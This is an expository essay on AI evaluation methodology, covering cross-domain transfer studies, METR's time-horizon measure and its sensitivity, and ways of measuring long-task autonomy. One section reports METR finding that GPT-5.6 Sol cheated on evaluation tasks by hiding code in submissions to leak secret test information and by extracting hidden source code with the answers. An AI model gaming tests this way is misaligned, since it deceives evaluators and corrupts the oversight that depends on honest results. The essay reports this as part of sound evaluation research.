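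Evaluators can accept either view if they word the claim to match. If any route counts, they could write, "With this harness, the agent completed 27% of these office tasks in full, using code, files or the screen." This result does not measure how well the agent sees. If they compare accuracy with and without images, they could write, "The images raised accuracy on these questions by 25 points." To claim grounding, they need results from edited images, such as, "When we changed the detail that determined the answer, the model's answer changed correctly in 90% of cases, and it rarely changed when we altered something irrelevant." For screen tasks, they would also have to block the other routes or confirm from the logs that the agent used the screen.

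The invented benchmark currently supports none of these claims about charts except the count of passes. The evaluator could rerun the task in which the agent ignored the chart, then make several edited versions of each of the five charts, which takes much less work than writing new tasks. Testing the agent on the edited versions would show whether it reads these five charts, but not whether it reads charts in general.

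## What success in one domain shows about others

Suppose the invented agent does well in its reruns and on the edited charts. None of its tasks involves scheduling hospital staff, which has to account for holidays, qualifications and legal limits on working hours. Many readers would still expect the agent to do this well because it did well on its other tasks. This expectation is usually called transfer, but people use that word for three separate claims, each of which needs its own experiment.

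| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Models that score higher on office tasks also score higher on rotas | Test many models on both kinds of task and compare their scores |
| Training a model on office tasks makes it better at rotas | Test a model on rotas before and after the training, and give a copy of it the same amount of other training |
| This agent can cope with rotas, which are new to it | Give this agent rota tasks, and check as far as possible that its training contained nothing similar |

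Any of these can be true without the others. If developers train each new model on more office tasks and more rotas, newer models will score higher on both, even if training on one doesn't help with the other.

### Scores that rise together

Principal component analysis is the usual way to measure how closely scores on different benchmarks rise together. It uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If the models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, this one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first.

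If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k,

provided the analyst has put all the scores on the same scale. For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55%. If the ten were unrelated, it would be 10%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports such an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captured about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch AI estimated one from the five most similar models. This probably makes the first component look somewhat larger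 than it is, because an estimated score can't show how a model differs from the models used to estimate it.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but comparatively weak at video questions and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

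Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

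In the deep world, the agent's success at other tasks is a good reason to expect that it can draw up the rota. In the contingent world, that inference is sound only if some developer has thought rotas worth training for.

### Separating ability from model size

A common component could also reflect model size. Kearns (2025) examined this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between two groups of tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the shared variation, but much of it remains.

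Kearns also replaced principal components with a latent factor model,

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f its unobserved abilities, L how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e the errors peculiar to each test, such as those due to confusing wording. Principal component analysis has no error term, so it can mistake the quirks of a test for an ability.

In the standard version of this model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. When Kearns added the size of the AI models and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements of meaning such as spotting sarcasm, and reasoning over several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

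Another result in the thesis makes this doubtful. With the S-shaped relationship but without model size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve therefore split the dominant factor, and adding model size barely changed the shares. The number of abilities an analyst finds can depend on a technical choice such as the shape of the curve.

The new model was also slightly better than principal components at predicting scores on a held-out group of tasks. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 groups.

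### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ADeLe that defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. The researchers use a rubric that describes levels of each ability to rate how much of it a test question demands. They then work out how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, and use this profile to predict which new questions the model will answer correctly.

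In principle, this works for a domain where nobody has tested any model. For example, writing a rota takes a lot of attention and logical reasoning but little scientific knowledge, so an evaluator could rate some rota tasks on each of these demands and compare the ratings with the agent's profile.

The ADeLe Team tested such predictions on 15 models. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the method assigned the solved question the higher chance of success about 82% of the time on average when it had been trained on other questions from the same tasks. For new tasks, the figure was 80%, though these were also benchmark questions rather than long jobs. Guessing would give 50%. The newest models tested were from around the time of OpenAI's o1, and the team calls for an updated version that reflects more capable models and agents.

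The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The team made two lists for each of 14 benchmarks, one of the abilities the benchmark was claimed to measure and one of the abilities it actually measured. For nine of the benchmarks, the two lists had no abilities in common. SciBench had the highest overlap, at 40%.

The ADeLe Team objects to inferring abilities from a few factors because the factors depend on which models and tests are in the sample. If every model can count, or none can, counting explains none of the differences between them, and no factor for counting will appear. This matters less in psychology, because the structure of human abilities is stable and researchers spent decades assembling a wide range of tests. Studies of language models have variously found one, two or three factors, which the team attributes mainly to changing models and narrow sets of tests.

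This is a serious problem for predictions about the rota. If all past models were equally bad at rotas, an analysis of their scores would not reveal the missing ability. The team also says it is inconsistent to credit models with one to three abilities while calling their performance uneven. This argument is less persuasive as a reply to Epoch AI, in whose contingent world many separate abilities underlie a single component.

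### When a correlation breaks down

Correlations across past models can also mislead when a developer trains a new model to do well on one of the benchmarks. In this invented example, the first five models come from a period when developers improved everything at once.

| Model (invented example) | Office benchmark | Software benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22% |
| B | 40% | 28% |
| C | 50% | 42% |
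| D | 60% | 48% |
| E | 70% | 60% |
| C after special office training | 85% | 44% |

Across models A to E the correlation is 0.99, and the line that fits them best is

software score = 0.96 × office score − 8.

Then a developer trains model C on thousands of tasks that resemble the office benchmark. Its office score rises to 85%, for which the line predicts a software score of about 74%, but its actual software score is 44%. Past models had high office scores because they were better in general, while model C has one because of its special training. The line's prediction is the same in both cases because it depends only on the office score.

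The correlation across all six models, including the new one, is still 0.78. A reader who saw only that number would probably think the office benchmark predicts software performance well, even though its prediction for the new model was off by 30 points. Predictions often matter most for new models with unusual training, so an evaluator should check how far off the line is for each developer's latest model, as well as how well it fits overall.

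### Training on office work

Specialized training doesn't always have such narrow effects. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks and then tested it on software repairs. In a typical office task, the agent uses documents, spreadsheets and online services to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew. A program checks the result against several criteria.

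The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,000 runs in which another model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded or nearly succeeded at the office tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each task eight times and the reward for each attempt was the share of criteria it met. The training tasks included no software engineering, and the researchers did not use the outside benchmarks to tune the training or choose the final version. They tested the model under the same conditions before and after training.

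| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks held back from training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 points |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 points |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 points |

The software gain is about 42 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The trained model passed 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had passed. If the two versions were equally good and the tasks independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. The percentage gain on office tasks is larger but less certain, because only 40 tasks were held out from training. The trained model gained 12 of them and lost five, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

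Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned general habits for long tasks, such as gathering the relevant information and checking its work. After training, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of software runs, up from 37.5%, and its patches were about a quarter as long. In one office task, the original model extracted 44 books from a library catalogue without checking whether it had read the whole file. In a software task, it removed some functions without looking for other code that still used them. The trained model made both checks. The researchers picked these cases from tasks that only the trained model passed, so the cases illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

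The gain in software is evidence of transfer, but its cause is unclear. The results come from one model and one training run. The researchers didn't vary the task features they think matter, or compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of software training. The model was first trained to imitate Kimi K2.6, which may have learned to check its work partly from programming, so some of the transfer could have come from imitation. Results from after that stage would help separate its effect from that of the later training, but the researchers report none. Surge AI, where the researchers work, sells training data, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

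The experiment also doesn't show that office training can teach a model to program. The original model already passed a fifth of the repair tasks, and the researchers suggest that the training made it better at using its existing knowledge. The training might not help at all in a domain where the model knew almost nothing.

### Lessons carried from one project to another

An agent can also carry over lessons in written notes, without further training. *EngramBench* tests this with 30 learning tasks and 13 transfer tasks. Tan and colleagues designed it around "capability overlap without solution overlap". For example, an agent might learn from a billing project how to avoid charging a customer twice when a request is repeated, then apply the same idea in a booking system with entirely different code. The agent can't change its notes once the transfer tasks begin, and it can't see the old projects.

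The benchmark's domains are all areas of business software, and its projects use much the same programming tools. "Cross-domain" therefore means something like moving from billing software to booking software. Even perfect results would be weak evidence that an AI system could do a different kind of work, such as negotiating a hospital rota with the staff.

The published comparison is even narrower, because Tan and colleagues ran only four of the 13 transfer tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.5 as the only model. With 20 notes from the learning tasks, the agent passed 51.25% of the hidden checks, compared with 46.63% without notes. The score rose by 14.8 points on one task and fell by 1.5 on another. The clearest effect was on average coding time, which dropped from 189 to 84 minutes.

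Two further comparisons make it harder to say what transferred. Notes made after the researchers had removed about 70% of the learning history scored 52.60%, slightly better than the full notes. A set of just three basic notes scored 48.36% and saved no time. The second result suggests that the content of the notes matters, but that comparison also changed the number of notes. The researchers designed it after seeing earlier results and call it exploratory.

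The paper links each transfer task to events in the learning histories, and states that such a link doesn't show that the notes captured the lesson or that the agent used it successfully. These qualifications are more accurate than the paper's conclusion that the benchmark verifies "deep, cross-domain capability transfer". A better test would give another agent 20 sensible programming notes that did not come from the learning tasks. If that agent did equally well, the gain would be due to good general advice.

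### The same models in different domains

Neither correlations nor training experiments reveal how well a particular system does in another domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared models across nine existing benchmarks and a set of self-driving data. It estimated each model's time horizon from

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × log₂(h / t),

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β is how strongly success depends on length. Multiple-choice tests needed a correction for guessing.

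Horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly similar, at 50 to 200 minutes or more, but those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software had a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes in visual computer use, so an evaluator who assumed it could also do 100-minute jobs on a screen would have badly overestimated it.

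Rates of improvement were more similar across domains than levels of capability were. Computer use was roughly two years behind the other domains but was improving about as fast. The horizon for self-driving, however, doubled only about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for one set of mathematics problems. Over two years, those rates would multiply the self-driving horizon by 2.3 and the mathematics horizon by 256.

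The figure for computer use is uncertain because METR had no task-by-task results for OSWorld, so it worked from overall scores and assumed that β was 0.6, as in its own software tasks. If a model passes 12% of a set of equally long tasks, its horizon is about a tenth of the task length when β is 0.6, but only about 3% when β is 0.4. The cause of the gap is also unclear. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying text instead of interpreting a picture.

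Sometimes a time horizon makes no sense in another domain. In video understanding, one model correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Questions about longer videos don't necessarily take more steps to answer, so this figure is a poor measure of how much work the model can do.

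These models are from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 40-to-100-fold gap doesn't describe current ones. In a January 2026 post for METR, a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper repeated the figure and added that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking newer models.

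Newer scores show that computer use has improved a great deal. If all OSWorld-Verified tasks were equally long and β were 0.6, Claude Fable 5's 86% score would correspond to a horizon about eight times that length. This isn't enough to calculate today's gap, because software horizons have also grown and agents can do many OSWorld tasks with little clicking.

The comparison also doesn't show how models perform in domains that are new to them, since developers may have trained them for any of these domains. The benchmarks mostly cover work that AI is relatively good at. METR notes that they barely test the main skills of management and nursing, so performance probably varies more across all work than across these benchmarks.

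### Chollet's case for measuring learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure if the question is how a system will handle new ones. A developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages in his formula, it is roughly

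efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two agents reach 80% on a hospital's rota system, one after five worked examples and the other after 500. An ordinary benchmark gives them the same score. If they started with the same knowledge, the one that needed five examples is a much better choice for the next unfamiliar system.

Chollet designed a test called ARC to apply this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as objects and counting. The private test puzzles differ from the public ones, so that neither the system nor its developer can prepare for them individually.

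Chollet is right that most claims about transfer leave out what the system had already learned. But the denominator of his formula is very hard to measure for a commercial language model, because outsiders don't know what was in its training data. Epoch AI's proposal to test models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark has the same problem, since nobody outside the companies can be sure what counts as unusual. Developers can also train on puzzles like Chollet's, and a high score would then reflect more experience, just as on any other test.

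A hospital that only needs good rotas can test an agent on rotas directly, without caring how many examples the developer used. The number of examples matters when the work keeps changing, or when someone claims that the agent will manage untested domains. Even then, a developer with enough money might train for so many domains that customers rarely reach a new one. In Epoch AI's contingent world, this kind of progress could continue for a long time, but somebody would have to pay for each improvement.

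### Testing a prediction about a new domain

Success in one domain justifies a numerical prediction about another when earlier models' scores in the two domains are closely related, and the new model was trained similarly and scores within their range. The harness should also give the new model similar tools in both domains. No such relationship exists yet for rotas. The agent's success with calendars and spreadsheets makes a trial on a rota reasonable, but doesn't support predicting a particular success rate.

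The evaluator could ask hospital planners to write 20 rota tasks and estimate how long each takes. Before running the agent, the evaluator should write down the expected score, the reason for it, and the result that would count against it. The evaluator should also run several older models on the same tasks to see whether office scores predict rota scores at all. To measure how quickly the agent learns, the evaluator could retest it on new tasks after giving it one, five and twenty worked examples.

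Suppose the evaluator predicts 80% and the agent passes nine of the 20 tasks. The Wilson interval is 26% to 66%, so the prediction was wrong for tasks like these. The evaluator should then check the logs for missing tools or unclear instructions, and run the agent again if there were any. If the agent still does badly with a fair setup, its success elsewhere was a poor guide to its performance on rotas.

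A correct prediction would support a claim about rotas but hardly any claim about new domains in general. To support a general claim, the evaluator would have to repeat the exercise in many domains, preferably drawn at random from a list made by someone else. Even if the predictions held in all ten domains tested, they could still fail in about a quarter of the domains on the list.

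## What timed tasks show about autonomy over longer periods

The invented agent passed three of its five multi-hour builds. A reader might conclude that it could soon run a week-long project with little help. The best-known evidence for such conclusions is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's performance as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and suggested that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with individual steps.

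### From human times to a horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

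Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the same kind of curve to the success rates as in its comparison of domains. Solved for P, the chance of success, the equation is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is again the task's length, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. (The comparison of domains used base-2 logarithms, which make β about 30% smaller.) Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

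t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose h is four hours. With a β of 0.6, the agent has a 70% chance on a one-hour task and 30% on a 16-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. With a β of 1.2, the chances are 84% and 16%, and the 80% horizon is 76 minutes.

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of 16 has a quarter of the weight of a task on its own. The error bars come from a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's creators wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

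The invented benchmark can't support such a curve, because its only long tasks are also its only new programs.

### Human labour and running time

A four-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, so it doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for four hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run for a week without accomplishing anything. 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time.

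In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured running time directly. They extended their benchmark to 77 tasks, gave each run three hours, and graded the work every 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra reached the pass mark on 36 tasks at some checkpoint, and on 34 of them within the first hour. Hunyuan hy4 typically needed 121 minutes to solve a task, although it used fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol (a median of 58 compared with 68). Each of its steps took 141 seconds, compared with 23 for the fastest model, so running time depends partly on how quickly a company's servers respond.

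The people in METR's comparison are also new to the task. METR says a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, and the agent's horizon would be shorter if measured in that person's hours.

### The few tasks at the top of the scale

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Only five take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

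The estimates of task length are rough. METR calculates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take four hours or 64. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest.

A few tasks can therefore change a time horizon substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

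In March 2026, METR tested how much recent models' horizons depend on its choices in the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a penalty on steep curves, which METR had included by mistake | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually similar, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
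| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower | Less affected |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower (0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |

When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its results. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to correct it.

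The alternative curves mostly gave estimates within the published intervals, which already span about a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats such runs.

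| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The invented benchmark gave 70% when invalid passes counted as failures and 82% when they were discarded. Here the highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the results barely limit how high the second estimate could be.

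Of the three values, 11.3 hours is the most defensible measure of what the model did by permitted means. It could still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been available. METR regards none of the values as robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research work, based on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

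### A constant chance of failure

The simplest model of long work assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h:

P = (1/2)^(t/h).

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32h, so under this model the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon for every agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

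The gap suggests that the agent's success declines more gradually with task length than the model assumes. The agent fails more of the short tasks than a constant rate would predict, and passes more of the very long ones. This could happen simply because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

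Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate over the course of each task, but its 50% horizon is 20 hours for half of the tasks and 30 minutes for the other half. On the whole set, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18 instead of the 0.32 expected under the constant-failure model, even though that model is exactly right for each half.

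Part of the gap could also come from the analysis. METR fitted Opus 4.5's curve before removing the mistaken penalty that made curves too shallow. If the correction changed this model's horizons by the largest amounts in the table for other curves, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon 54 minutes. The ratio would be 0.29, close to the ratio predicted by a constant failure rate. Two reported horizons are therefore not enough to show whether agents fail at a constant rate.

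METR doesn't treat the two horizons as independent estimates. Both come from one curve with two parameters, which can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only on tasks it usually fails, its curve can become shallower and its 80% horizon can fall. A more flexible curve would need more tasks than METR has.

### Comparing a long task with its parts

An agent can fail long tasks more often than short ones because there are more steps to get wrong, and the steps themselves may be harder. Earlier work can also make later work harder, for instance when an agent builds on its own faulty code or loses track of the goal in a long transcript. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that reports no new experiment, proposes a way to separate the effect of having more steps from the other causes.

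The evaluator divides a long task into stages, each with its own check. The agent attempts each stage separately, starting from a state in which the earlier stages are complete and correct. If it passes stage i with probability qᵢ, the expected success rate for the whole task is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Then the agent does the whole task in one run, and the evaluator compares the two rates:

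Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

Γ is the "horizon residual". Suppose a task has four repairs and the agent passes each one 80% of the time when tested separately. It should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of full runs. If it does so in only 10%, Γ is 1.41, which means it succeeded about a quarter as often as expected. A Γ near zero would mean extra chances to fail explain the whole decline. A negative Γ would mean the agent did better than expected, perhaps because it noticed and fixed its own mistakes.

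A precise estimate of Γ requires many attempts at the whole task. With 20 attempts at each repair and 20 at the whole task, the standard error is 0.71 by Peng and colleagues' approximate variance formula. The 95% interval for Γ is 0.02 to 2.80, so the shortfall could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of 16. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the whole-task attempts, only two of which succeeded.

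No study that Peng and colleagues reviewed carries out the whole procedure, but a few supply parts of it. In ChainSWE, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These figures are rates per bug, so having more bugs to fix can't explain the drop. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same system had solved from correct code. Some of these 318 would have happened even if the agents had started from correct code, since agents often fail when they retry a task they have solved.

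SWE-Milestone is harder to interpret. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. If a milestone depends on four earlier ones and each of the five has an 80% chance of success, compounding alone reduces the chance of completing all five to 33%. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs in which the agent compressed its history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but compression may be more common in runs that are already going badly.

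The residual also depends on how the evaluator divides the task. A checkpoint may include the location of a fault that the agent would have to find in a full run. The separate stages may together allow more time and tokens than the full run. An agent may also solve the first stage in a valid way that doesn't fit the prepared start of the second. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable divisions could give residuals with opposite signs, and want evaluators to draw a conclusion only when all the divisions they chose in advance give the same sign. To find the cause of a positive residual, the evaluator still has to change one thing at a time, such as clearing the history while keeping the files.

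### What long authored tasks leave out

The stages of an authored task are at least fixed in advance. Long projects at work usually have features that such tasks lack:

- **Changing goals.** A customer may change the order in the second week, whereas most authored tasks end with the instruction they began with.
- **Colleagues.** The suite behind the original time horizons had no tasks with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person. METR's author therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean working with a manager's usual feedback or with none.
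- **Shared context.** An employee remembers why the team rejected a design last year. METR's tasks are self-contained so that people and agents start equal.
- **Costly errors.** An agent in a container can delete the wrong files without harming anyone. At work, one such mistake may outweigh many successes.

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to delegation because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, which agrees with the rule of three. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes, because if 2% were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

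METR has since begun to fill some of these gaps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

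### Single long projects

Researchers can also study long work by following an agent through one large, realistic project, as Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in their open-world evaluations. Such a project can include the changing requirements and awkward outside systems that authored suites leave out. One valid success shows that the job is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. The Wilson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 21% to 100%. That interval assumes the project was chosen at random, but people are more likely to publicise a project that worked.

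In July 2026, an AI working under supervision ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port is a large job, but its goal is unusually clear because the old program shows what the new one should do. The supervision also makes it hard to attribute the result to the AI alone.

Suppose porting a program takes 20 stages and the agent has an 80% chance of passing each. Without help, it would finish about 1% of the time. If a supervisor repaired every failed stage, the project would always finish, after four repairs on average. A finished program can therefore come from an agent that would almost never succeed alone. To judge the agent's share of the work, a reader needs a record of every intervention, including what the supervisor noticed and how long the correction took. This record could also provide rough success rates for each stage, for use in the method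 that Peng and colleagues propose.

### Measurements inside AI companies

Some critics think time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's data with results from AI companies' own research tasks. He puts the 80% horizon on those tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that convert a general capability index into METR-style horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

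Much of that difference may be due to whose time is used as the baseline. Naam notes that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled people in METR's comparison. A factor of ten would reduce the gaps to about four and three. He also compares against extrapolated horizons, since METR had no reliable measurement for the newest models on its old suite.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable impression of similar work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

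These rates can be turned into rough horizons with METR's curve, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points per curve are very little data, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, the results in the table can support both the claim that progress is rapid and Naam's claim that agents are dependable for only a few minutes. The choice between them depends on whether someone can check the agent's work and try again when it fails.

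### The trend and the individual values

Other objections concern the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. This undermines statements about how much "better" a model has become. A claim about the length of human work an agent can replace doesn't require equal steps, but the tasks must be representative. METR's author concedes that the method doesn't suit every set of tasks. In SWE-Lancer,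 a model's success was unrelated to a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

METR's main reply is that the long-run trend is much more reliable than any one model's time horizon. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error can change the trend only if the proportional error varies with task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis with mostly AI-written code, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.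 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

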